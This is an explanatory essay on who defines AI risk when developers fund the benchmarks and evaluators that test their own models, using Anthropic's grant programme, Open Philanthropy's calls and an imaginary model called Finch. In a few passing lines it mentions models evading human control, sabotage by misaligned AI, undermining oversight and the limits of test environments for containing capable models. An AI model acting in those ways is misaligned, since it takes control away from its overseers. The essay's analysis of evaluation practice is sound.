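# Who should define "safe" and "risky" AI when a company funds the benchmarks that judge its own models

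## How AI companies come to pay for tests of their own models

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, test each new model for dangerous abilities before they release it. They do much of this testing themselves and turn to outside organisations for the rest, often paying for the work of writing or running a test, or for the computing time it uses. People who study the practice call it a company-pays model when the company both chooses and pays its evaluator. Financial auditing works in much the same way and has long drawn complaints about conflicts of interest. AI testing adds a complication, because the company that pays has often also decided what counts as dangerous.

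### The basic terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A tester might ask a model twenty times to explain why a laboratory procedure failed, then have a biologist grade the answers. Some evaluations measure ability and others test for bad behaviour such as lying, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. One well-known example, Massive Multitask Language Understanding, consists of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from philosophy to medicine. In 2024, TIME reported that two OpenAI models scored 88% and 92.3% on it. People can use these scores to rank the two models, but to judge whether either one is dangerous, someone has to link a score to a harm.

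Companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which risks they test for and what they will do at given levels of risk. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Each class of harm named in a framework is a risk category, and the usual example is help with biological weapons. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the company has to respond. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a model that could substantially help someone develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It says most frameworks have two stages. Staff first assess whether the model crosses a threshold. If it does, they add safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

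A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit.

### Five roles, and one imaginary model

Between a worry about AI and a decision about a particular model there are five jobs to do:

1. naming the risks
2. setting the threshold
3. paying for the test
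4. running it
5. acting on the result

One company can control what evaluators assess, who tests, who pays, what the public sees and how people read the results. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading developers largely do.

Suppose a company called Northgate is about to release a model called Finch. Its staff first list the risks they fear in a framework with three categories: biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. They leave out the risk that lonely users will come to depend on Finch for companionship. The staff don't think this is harmless, but they don't have to test for it before release because no category covers it. Real companies face criticism for similar omissions. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team,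 complained in the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers that already exist, such as military uses of AI that kill people now.

Northgate then decides that Finch would be dangerous if it could guide a person with ordinary laboratory training through work that normally takes a specialist. Testing that directly would be slow and perhaps unsafe, so the staff instead use a hundred questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. They set the threshold at 70 correct answers, though a government biosecurity official might have picked 50.

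Northgate pays a small group of biologists to write test questions that do not exist yet. The biologists do careful and honest work, and they have no other customer for such questions. Nobody writes a test about lonely users because Northgate has set aside no money for one.

Northgate's engineers or the biologists could then put the questions to Finch, using a copy of the model that the public has not seen. The choice matters because a score depends on how hard the tester tries, including how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use and whether its safeguards are switched on. OpenAI let outside testers in biology and cybersecurity work on GPT-5 both with and without its safeguards, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Control over publication tends to come with the role of tester, since the contract that lets an outsider run a test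 usually also governs what the outsider may publish.

Finch scores 62, below the threshold of 70, so Northgate releases it with its ordinary safeguards. If the threshold had been 50, Northgate would have had to add stronger safeguards or wait. Even when a model crosses the threshold, the company decides whether the new safeguards are sufficient. It can also change what it has promised, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it overhauled its safety framework, the responsible scaling policy. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Anthropic no longer promises to pause development if it thinks its models are unsafe.

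Northgate's staff determined much of the verdict before anyone wrote a question, when they chose the list of categories and the number 70. Nobody cheated, since the biologists wrote fair questions and the engineers reported the true score.

METR tests models with donated money and its own methods, while the developer grants access and decides what to do about the findings. In 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, chose the firm Scale AI to test models on its behalf, and the two agreed to write the testing criteria together, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. OpenAI has recently invited some scrutiny of its choice of tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the nonprofit Transluce will examine the company's evaluations of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend,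 and look for what they miss. This lets an outsider help identify risks, though OpenAI still makes the final decision.

Any reform can be judged by which of the five roles it would take away from the company. If a public fund had paid Northgate's biologists, the funding would have been more independent, but the three categories and the 70 would not have changed.

### Why the companies pay

The idea of neutral testing came before most of the company funding for it. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. She founded the group that became METR. In a submission to the US government, Anthropic (2023) asked for more funding of evaluation research, arguing that rigorous tests take a great deal of time and money. By July 2024 the company was offering money itself because,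 as its *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* put it, demand for good evaluations was "outpacing the supply".

Good tests are expensive. Multiple-choice questions are fairly cheap to write, but the leading models now score so highly on routine tests that evaluators need harder and more realistic ones. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a client who wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which a model has to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, Canal said, EquiStamp would have to buy such flaws on the exploit market at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and running the test also takes a lot of computing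 power.

AI companies sometimes run tests themselves because outside testers lack the equipment. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, it wanted to know how dangerous they could become if someone retrained them for harm. OpenAI judged that few organisations outside the major laboratories had the infrastructure for those experiments, so it ran them itself and asked outsiders to review the method.

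Qualified evaluators are also scarce. An evaluator of biological risk has to know both biology and how to elicit a model's full ability, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that few experts know both. AI companies want to hire the same people. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an appeal for donations that the group competes directly with AI companies for staff and that the companies' soaring pay limits whom it can hire.

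Outside funding also cannot buy access to the model. A foundation could pay for Northgate's hundred questions and for the biologists' time, but only Northgate can provide Finch. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who receives access to their models and in what form. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sums up many developers' commitments as using outside evaluators "where appropriate", and most of those evaluators have never seen a developer's live internal systems. In a typical example, OpenAI undertakes to work with third parties if it deems that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, evaluators have to stay on the companies' good side.

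Public money has done little to change this. METR describes its contract with the European AI Office as a small part of its income, although the AI Security Institute, a British government body, also funds it. Scale AI argued in 2025 that governments could spend time and money on their own testing infrastructure and still fail to meet demand. Scale AI was selling the alternative, so its forecast deserves some skepticism, but Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

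Donors have started funding evaluators faster than governments have. METR took in $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and had raised about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). This weakens the claim that only companies can pay, but mainly for METR, the most famous evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on the firms they assess. Companies can also outspend any donor. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation, an average of at least $200 million a year each.

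AI companies have several reasons to pay for outside tests of their models. A test can catch mistakes that the developer's own staff missed, and it makes a safety claim easier to believe. Experts told the Associated Press that the calls for caution and testing might also bring the companies political influence and make them more attractive to investors ahead of their share offerings. Six large companies also have a public promise to keep, because they pledged in the White House Accord in September 2026 to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. None of these motives makes a test bad, but a company that mainly wants reassurance has less reason to pay for a test likely to embarrass it.

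### Grants, contracts and gifts

A company can fund tests of its own models by paying for a benchmark, hiring an evaluator, or donating to one. Each form of funding gives the company influence over different roles in the testing.

A company that funds a benchmark pays for a tool that other developers may also use. In 2026 Anthropic launched a $5 million grant programme for open-source evaluations of how AI affects users' wellbeing, including what happens when someone seeks companionship from a model. Northgate left this harm off its list, so company money can widen the range of tests as well as narrow it. The grantees work independently and decide what counts as a pass or a fail, but Anthropic chose the subject and published guidance on what makes such a test rigorous. It advises, for instance, that clinical experts help design the test and that the test penalise needless refusals as well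 as harmful answers. Much of this is good method, but the advice on refusals also reflects Anthropic's view, which others may well share, that a safe model does not turn people away too readily.

Benchmark funding can also go undisclosed. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed did not know this, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

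A company that hires an evaluator pays for work on a particular model, usually under a contract and a deadline. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment, in cash or in credits for using its models, and states that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the money. The kind of work a company orders matters as much as the payment. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessors who confirm a developer's work from those who bring their own methods. If the biologists in the story were hired to confirm Northgate's work, they would check whether its hundred questions measured what it claimed and whether the score was right. They could do that job perfectly without asking why the list had three categories. If they were hired to use their own methods, they might find a danger that the questions missed, although Northgate would still have chosen the subject by choosing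 biologists.

Anthropic has a very large contract of this kind with Accenture, whose staff will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic will pay for their work directly, but in a statement quoted in AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, it said the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term.

A donation supports an organisation without ordering a test, and it can be far larger than a grant for a benchmark, even when both come from the same foundation. *Funders*, the donor list of Epoch AI, the nonprofit that built FrontierMath, shows that Coefficient Giving gave $70,000 for FrontierMath in March 2025 and $22.7 million in general support in October 2026. An organisation that receives general support chooses its own research questions. If the donor were an AI company, it would influence the organisation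 mostly through the chance that it might not give again.

METR avoids that by refusing money from AI companies. It now also turns down gifts from employees of the leading ones, which it was once open to accepting within limits. But it still gets a great deal of free model use from the companies, which is close to a donation in kind. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that this free use and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the developers.

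### What is in dispute

The most common worry is that auditors will be afraid to criticise the companies that pay them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might ask after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?" Better contracts and more varied funders could greatly reduce that fear. They would do less about Northgate's three categories and its 70, which shaped the verdict on Finch even though everyone involved was honest and unafraid.

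Company funding may produce tests that would otherwise not exist, but it may also determine in advance what those tests can find. A single grant can do both, so blanket praise or condemnation of company money is not useful. Judging each grant requires asking what would have been tested without it, and who would then have identified the risks and set the threshold.

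## How a company's risk categories become the terms of a grant

On 1 July 2024 Anthropic offered to pay outside organisations to build new tests of advanced AI models. It needed some of the tests to decide how dangerous its own model, Claude, had become, and it told applicants in some detail what it wanted them to measure.

Two imaginary applicants help show how much room that left. A biologist wants to find out whether a model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. A psychologist wants to find out whether lonely people come to depend on a model, which is the harm that the imaginary company Northgate left off its list.

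### What Anthropic wanted to buy

Anthropic put its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) at the top of its priorities. These are a graded set of safety and security requirements, and the level that applies to a model depends on what the model can do. Anthropic then placed its released models at ASL-2. ASL-3 and ASL-4 carry stricter requirements, so the company needed tests that could tell it when a model had become capable enough to need them. (The levels belong to the responsible scaling policy, which Anthropic later overhauled.)

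This heading covered six subjects: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models that act on their own, other threats to national security, social manipulation, and misalignment. Anthropic had worked out some in much more detail than others. In the biologist's field, it prioritized two abilities: helping someone create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, and designing a new and more harmful one. Anthropic had therefore already chosen the danger to be tested, though the biologist could choose the laboratory tasks, the format of the questions and the experts who graded the answers.

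Applicants working on national security had more to decide. Anthropic asked them to write their own threat models (accounts of who might misuse a model and how) and turn these into measurements. For social manipulation, it acknowledged that someone still had to develop a sound theory of how persuasive AI makes the world more dangerous. An applicant who supplied that theory would have largely defined the risk.

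The psychologist would have applied under a separate heading, for broader measures of ability and safety. There Anthropic asked for tens of thousands of difficult science questions, tests in more languages, and better checks on the filters that detect harmful answers. It also asked for tests of social effects, including bias, discrimination, dependence, attachment and economic impacts. It defined none of these, so the psychologist could decide what counted as unhealthy dependence.

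A high score on a biological weapons test could help move Claude to a stricter safety level, but in the announcement Anthropic attached no such consequence to a bad result on dependence. The psychologist would have had more freedom than the biologist, but the psychologist's test would have had less bearing on whether Anthropic released the model.

Applicants could avoid the question of danger by building tools. Anthropic wanted software that would let experts write tests without knowing how to code, and it hoped to run regular trials in which thousands of people attempted tasks with or without a model's help.

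### The ten principles

Anthropic also published ten principles of a good evaluation. Most are sound advice that even a critic of the company could accept. Anthropic advises test writers to keep their questions out of training data, compare the model with human experts, and prefer 1,000 questions to 100 if quality doesn't drop. It also recommends starting with one to five questions and reading the model's answers before writing more.

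The advice on difficulty is more closely tied to Anthropic's own categories. The company wanted tests relevant to the abilities listed for ASL-3 or ASL-4, "and/or human-expert level behavior". The "and/or" means that an applicant who rejected the levels could still propose a test of expert chemistry. It does little to help the psychologist, because a model may not need expert skill to make a lonely person depend on it.

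Anthropic's advice on threat models was that a high score should ideally convince experts that the model could cause a major incident. In the company's experience, when models did well on a test, experts usually realised that the result was not enough to worry them. This advice also suits the biologist better, because an epidemic is a major incident, while dependence builds up over months in many separate people and may never produce one distinct event.

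Even for the biologist, the advice is incomplete, because Anthropic's wording covers tests that raise false alarms but not tests that miss real dangers. Northgate's model Finch scored 62 against a threshold of 70. On harder questions it might have scored only 30, which would have looked much more reassuring, even though Finch would have been just as able to guide an amateur through the laboratory work. A company is likely to notice false alarms because they cost it money, through delays and extra safeguards, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a missed danger. Anthropic probably did not word the principle with this in mind, since elsewhere in the call it asked for tests that measure real-world risks accurately.

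Anthropic offered the principles as advice rather than conditions. But it published no other criteria for choosing among proposals, so a sensible applicant would have followed them.

### Selection and revision

Anthropic's staff read the proposals and chose among them, and the company mentioned no outside panel. At this stage, applicants controlled only the content of their proposals.

Successful applicants then had a few weeks to design and try out a pilot, according to The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools*, which quoted the application page. If the pilot went well, Anthropic would either expand the project or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished test. The terms were fairly generous in that developers could also share their work with others or sell it, including to governments, researchers and AI safety laboratories.

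While building a test, developers could consult Anthropic's specialists, including its Frontier Red Team, which probes models for dangerous abilities, and the team that fine-tunes its models. Anthropic said that a test usually needs several rounds of revision, and its staff had seen enough tests go wrong to be useful critics. A developer could ignore their suggestions, but would know that the same company would later decide whether to buy the test. Showing a test to the people who train the model also carries some risk, because the model's score will no longer mean much if the test's contents influence the training, even by accident.

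### Did researchers have to accept the definitions?

On the day Anthropic announced its program, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024) warned that researchers might have to accept definitions of AI safety they disagreed with. It also pointed to a commercial motive, since a company can use a benchmark to show that its models are better than its rivals'. Four days later, BigDATAwire's *Anthropic Looks To Fund Advanced AI Benchmark Development* (2024) repeated the worry about definitions and questioned whether Google and OpenAI would accept the new benchmarks. Zora Lin, a reporter for the outlet BTW, wrote that some experts thought talk of catastrophic risk could distract from more pressing regulatory questions.

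This is weak as a complaint about how Anthropic treated applicants. Nobody had to apply, and Anthropic asked for tests of its safety levels in only one of its three priority areas. A company that has promised to act when its model becomes dangerous also needs tests that can detect this, so it was reasonable for Anthropic to fund some.

The objection is stronger when it is about which tests get built. Suppose twenty groups win grants, and all of them sincerely believe biological weapons are the greatest danger. None of them changed their views to get the money, but researchers who disagree didn't apply, so the public gets twenty tests for biological weapons and none for dependence on AI.

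How much this matters depends on whether someone else would have paid for the missing tests.

### Who else was paying

The obvious alternative in 2024 was Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In November 2023 it had begun offering grants of $300,000 to $3 million for benchmarks of AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether agents would soon be able to replace large numbers of workers, cause large-scale destruction, or greatly speed up research.

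Open Philanthropy's programme was a realistic alternative for the biologist, provided the test involved an agent. It was a worse option for the psychologist than Anthropic's programme, because Open Philanthropy would not consider tests of a model's values, ethics or fairness, tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, or broader studies of AI's effects on the world. It clarified several of these exclusions in April 2024, about two months before Anthropic invited work on refusals and social effects.

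Open Philanthropy also drew on some of Anthropic's categories for its own grants. It gave Anthropic's ASL-3 tests as an example of eligible work, and it used Anthropic's sample tasks, each of which would take an expert roughly two to eight hours, as a standard for how consequential the hardest tasks in a new benchmark should be. A company's definitions can therefore shape grants that the company does not pay for. The grantees also needed access to the companies' models. Anthropic agreed to let them use its latest public model for free, and OpenAI agreed to consider raising their usage limits.

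The AI Safety Fund, another source of money, had given more than $5 million to a group of 11 grantees, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. These topics would again suit the biologist better than the psychologist.

The psychologist's best chances came later, from AI companies. In December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health, and it received more than 1,000 entries, according to OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025). An equal split would have given each entry less than $2,000. Researchers evidently had far more ideas for studying these harms than money to pursue them.

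Anthropic's wellbeing grants followed in August 2026, on terms that meet much of the criticism from 2024. Its guidance for applicants, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, does not mention the safety levels. Applicants define what counts as a pass or a fail and cite evidence for why the measure matters. The company suggests at least 100 distinct items for a test that uses long conversations, and it asks applicants to check automated scoring against human experts. Vota (2026), in *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis*, reports that grants will typically be between $500,000 and $1.5 million, that Anthropic will not veto or delay findings, and that grantees must disclose who paid them. The psychologist could accept these terms, but neither the announcement nor the guidance commits Anthropic to doing anything if Claude performs badly.

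In 2024, applicants who disliked Anthropic's safety levels but shared its fear of catastrophe could apply to other funders. Those who thought catastrophe was the wrong thing to worry about had fewer choices, and one of the better ones was to apply under the line on social effects in Anthropic's own call for proposals.

### What the grants produced

Anthropic does not appear to have published a list of the grants it made under the 2024 programme, the amount it spent, or the tests that came out of it, and its announcement gave no budget. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether its staff favoured proposals that fitted the safety levels, or whether anyone received money to study dependence. They also cannot tell whether Google or OpenAI ever used one of the tests, a question BigDATAwire raised. Anthropic might have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since models can learn published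 questions during training, but it could still name the grantees and the sums.

Open Philanthropy's grants are much easier to follow. In July 2024, the month of Anthropic's call, it awarded Stanford $2,937,000 for a benchmark of cyberattack ability, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. It gave Princeton $863,143 for a benchmark of how well AI can do AI research, according to Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark*.

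Some of the resulting tests were used on rival developers' models. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, a later call for work on capability evaluations, names two benchmarks funded through the 2023 call: Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and LAB-Bench, which covers skills for biology research. British and American government testers used both to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Zhang and colleagues (2024), who built *Cybench*, released their code and details of their runs, so any developer could use the benchmark. LLM Stats' *CyBench* lists scores of 100% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 39% for xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking.

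Outsiders can't tell whether charitable money produces more useful tests than company money, because there is too little public information about the tests Anthropic has funded.

### When the funder has no model to defend

OpenAI has supported benchmarks without using safety categories. In its Pioneers Program, which it announced in April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), its researchers help companies in fields such as law, finance, insurance and health care design tests for their own industries. OpenAI promised to publish the tests. It offered its researchers' time and mentioned no cash grants.

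The participants in this programme help define what counts as good work, but not what counts as dangerous. They have real influence, because a firm that builds software for insurers probably knows more than OpenAI about what a good claims report looks like. But OpenAI chose the participants, beginning with a handful of start-ups, and offered to help train custom models for each company's three main uses. OpenAI's researchers would therefore help write an industry's test while improving models for the same industry, which makes it harder to know whether a good score reflects general ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to create AI benchmarks that better reflect real-world use cases* noted that OpenAI had already faced scrutiny over FrontierMath.

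Open Philanthropy sells no models, yet it was stricter than Anthropic about which risks a benchmark could address. In the later call, which closed in April 2025, it required every new benchmark to be relevant to global catastrophe, meaning enormous harm, such as a threat to billions of lives. It was particularly interested in four abilities: doing AI research, mastering unfamiliar and hostile environments, undermining human oversight, and carrying out cyberattacks. Applicants could propose a different ability only if they had a specific threat model showing that a catastrophe would require it, which the psychologist could not have provided.

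A charity that pays for tests thus brings its own definition of risk, but its incentives differ from a company's. If a test shows that Claude is dangerous, Anthropic may have to pay for new safeguards or postpone a release. Open Philanthropy has no release to postpone, and it may lean the other way, since a funder that works to prevent catastrophes has some reason to look for evidence that they are coming. It also has personal ties to the field, some of which it disclosed. Ajeya Cotra, who led the 2023 call, was married to Paul Christiano. The call pointed applicants to tools from METR, an evaluator that began at a research centre Christiano had run.

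The difference in interests may help explain two of Open Philanthropy's requests. It wanted high scores to reflect high real-world ability and low scores to reflect poor ability. The requirement on low scores covers dangers that a test misses, which Anthropic's principle on threat models left out. Open Philanthropy also invited work towards bounties for people who could get a higher score out of a model than its developer had reported. On a test of dangerous abilities, a higher score would mean that the developer had underestimated the risk. An AI company could fund such a bounty too, but it would be paying people to show that its own safety claims were wrong.

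## What "safe" and "risky" mean, and who has a claim to decide

Two funders could pay for the same test of Northgate's model Finch, accept the same score, and still disagree about whether Finch is safe. A safety verdict combines a measurement, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm would be, with a value judgement about which harms count, whose harms count, and how much risk is acceptable.

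### A definition from engineering

Engineers dealt with this problem long before AI companies did. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national bodies that write technical standards. In a guide for drafting such standards, ISO/IEC (1990) defined safety as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The third edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), keeps this idea. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society".

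ISO/IEC also distinguish risk analysis, which means identifying hazards and estimating the risk, from risk evaluation, which means deciding whether that risk exceeds the tolerable level. Accident records and laboratory tests help with the analysis, but they can't determine the tolerable level, which according to ISO/IEC depends on social values, cost, and what is achievable. *Safety* (2023), an entry on electricity storage in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, advises defining intolerable risk case by case.

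Better measurement would not remove the need for a value judgement. Suppose Northgate knew everything about Finch's effects. Finch raises the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic that would kill 10,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, or one extra death a year on average. It also helps doctors catch mistakes, which saves 40 lives a year, and it leaves 5,000 users so attached to it that they withdraw from their friends. Three people could accept all these numbers and still disagree about whether to release Finch. Someone who only counts deaths would release it. Someone else would refuse, because the people who might die in the epidemic never agreed to the risk. A psychologist might hold Finch back until Northgate had dealt with the 5,000 users' attachment to it.

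Values also affect what people measure. ISO/IEC define harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. If a biased model wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant may suffer none of these, so an engineer who followed the definition strictly might never estimate the risk of discrimination.

ISO and IEC advise writers to avoid the word "safe" where they can, because readers tend to take it as a promise that there is no risk. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". By the same logic, Northgate should announce that Finch correctly answered 62 of 100 questions about failed laboratory work, without claiming that Finch is safe.

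### How AI companies use the word

AI developers often use "safety" in a different sense from engineers. A safety engineer assesses a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this downstream safety. People who work on the most advanced AI models usually ask about dangers that aren't tied to any one use, such as whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. The paper calls this upstream safety.

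Companies also call a model "safe" when they mean safe from a limited set of harms. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy "in the areas tracked under the Preparedness Framework". The statement is careful, but a reader who misses the qualification could easily think that OpenAI had cleared its models of every serious danger.

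Specialists do not agree on the vocabulary either. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Ilona Cohen of the security company HackerOne said she uses "AI security" for protecting AI systems from the world and "AI safety" for protecting the world from AI. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security at Carnegie Mellon University, urged people to fix problems rather than argue about definitions. That is good advice for a software flaw, which everyone agrees is a fault, but it is less useful for a chatbot that acts as a devoted companion, because its makers may consider that behavior the product's main appeal.

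### Can a model be safe by itself?

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a model usually can't be safe or unsafe by itself. Their AI Snake Oil essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, is mainly about misuse. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may contain only a reminder about a deadline, with the malicious part on the linked page. Because the model has no access to that page, a developer could keep it from writing phishing emails only by keeping it from writing emails at all.

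Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about biological weapons. Most of what an attacker would ask is ordinary biology, and the attacker would still have to obtain materials, grow the cells and spread the result. A model that refused all false claims could still help with disinformation, because people can mislead others with true statements. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false content did. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as in email scanners.

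If they are right, a benchmark score can provide only part of the measurement. ISO/IEC divide the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. Finch's score of 62 is evidence about whether Finch could help an attacker, but not about how many attackers would use it, whether they could buy the equipment, or how quickly doctors would contain an outbreak.

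Narayanan and Kapoor admit some of the argument's limits. They accept that certain outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used, so developers should train models to refuse to produce them. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argued that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that developers have to work out which is which.

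The argument is also weaker for models that act on their own, since the danger may then come from the model's own behaviour. After an incident in July 2026 involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on closed test environments alone to contain highly capable models. Yet many of the measures in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) are outside the model. For instance, the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors them when employees use them. It judges whether the protections as a whole suit the model's abilities and access, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommended.

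### What is on the lists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, which the company defines as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Neither company could have determined its definition by experiment, and the two definitions differ. An attack that killed 5,000 people would clearly meet OpenAI's, but people could argue about whether it met Anthropic's.

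Google DeepMind has a similar policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. The European Union has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with EU law.

Researchers have written broader lists of risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four categories of risk for auditors to examine. *We have no Science of safe AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, summarises an expert consensus report with an even broader list.

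| List | Main harms named | Not named |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known and new chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Cyberattacks as a separate category, discrimination, job losses, dependence on chatbots |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement. Under study: nuclear and radiological weapons, and several ways a model could escape control | Manipulation of the public, discrimination, job losses, dependence |
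| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned AI | Discrimination, job losses, dependence |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Discrimination, job losses and dependence are not among the four, but companies must also look for other risks, including to fundamental rights |
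| Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 | Misuse; unintended behaviour; theft of models or data; social effects such as addiction to AI and self-harm | Job losses; discrimination, unless auditors treat it as unintended behaviour |
| Consensus report summarised by the Centre for Future Generations | Malicious use; malfunctions, including discrimination and loss of control; wider effects on jobs, market concentration, privacy and the environment | Dependence on chatbots |

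The three companies list largely the same risks in their frameworks, and none lists discrimination, job losses or dependence. Anthropic deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on social effects, and OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many less severe harms. But the companies tie the risks listed in their frameworks most directly to stronger safeguards.

OpenAI publishes its criteria for choosing categories, which makes its value judgements unusually easy to see. It tracks a risk closely only if the risk meets five conditions:

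1. There is a plausible way for AI to cause the harm.
2. Testers can measure the relevant ability.
3. The harm would be severe.
4. People could not already cause it, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. The damage would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

Whether a harm is plausible is mostly a question of fact. But OpenAI had to decide that new dangers deserve closer tracking than old ones that AI makes somewhat worse, and that sudden damage deserves closer tracking than slow damage. Discrimination would probably not meet the fourth condition because employers discriminated long before 2021. Dependence would probably not meet the fifth because it builds up slowly, and a company could in principle correct it along the way. The condition on measurement also favours harms that somebody has already paid to measure.

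Laws can add risks to a company's list. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document explaining how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU. That document covers harmful manipulation, according to OpenAI (2026), though manipulation is not a category in the Preparedness Framework. Companies also influence the laws. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for AI legislation in California, New York and the EU.

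In the companies' defense, a long list of risks is easy to write when nobody has to act on it. The consensus report could include market concentration without committing anyone to delay a product, but a company that promised to hold back every model that might put someone out of work would probably never release one.

### Catastrophes and present harms

These omissions are part of a long-running argument about whether AI safety should concentrate on possible catastrophes or on harms that people already suffer. In an opinion piece about the British government's AI summit of November 2023, AlgoSoc (2023) said the focus on the most advanced models looked increasingly like "safety washing".

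The best argument for putting catastrophe first is that society may not get a chance to correct its mistakes. If a chatbot discriminates, people can document it, sue the company and demand a better version, but they have no comparable way to put right a pandemic that kills millions. OpenAI gives a related reason for its high bar, saying the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size.

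People who put present harms first reply that these harms are certain, while the catastrophes are forecasts, and that the victims tend to have little influence over AI companies. Remedies for present harms may also be weaker than people who put catastrophes first assume. At the Stanford workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council pointed out that existing legal protections for researchers cover security testing but do not clearly cover tests for bias or discrimination. A researcher documenting discrimination may therefore face more legal risk than one looking for security flaws.

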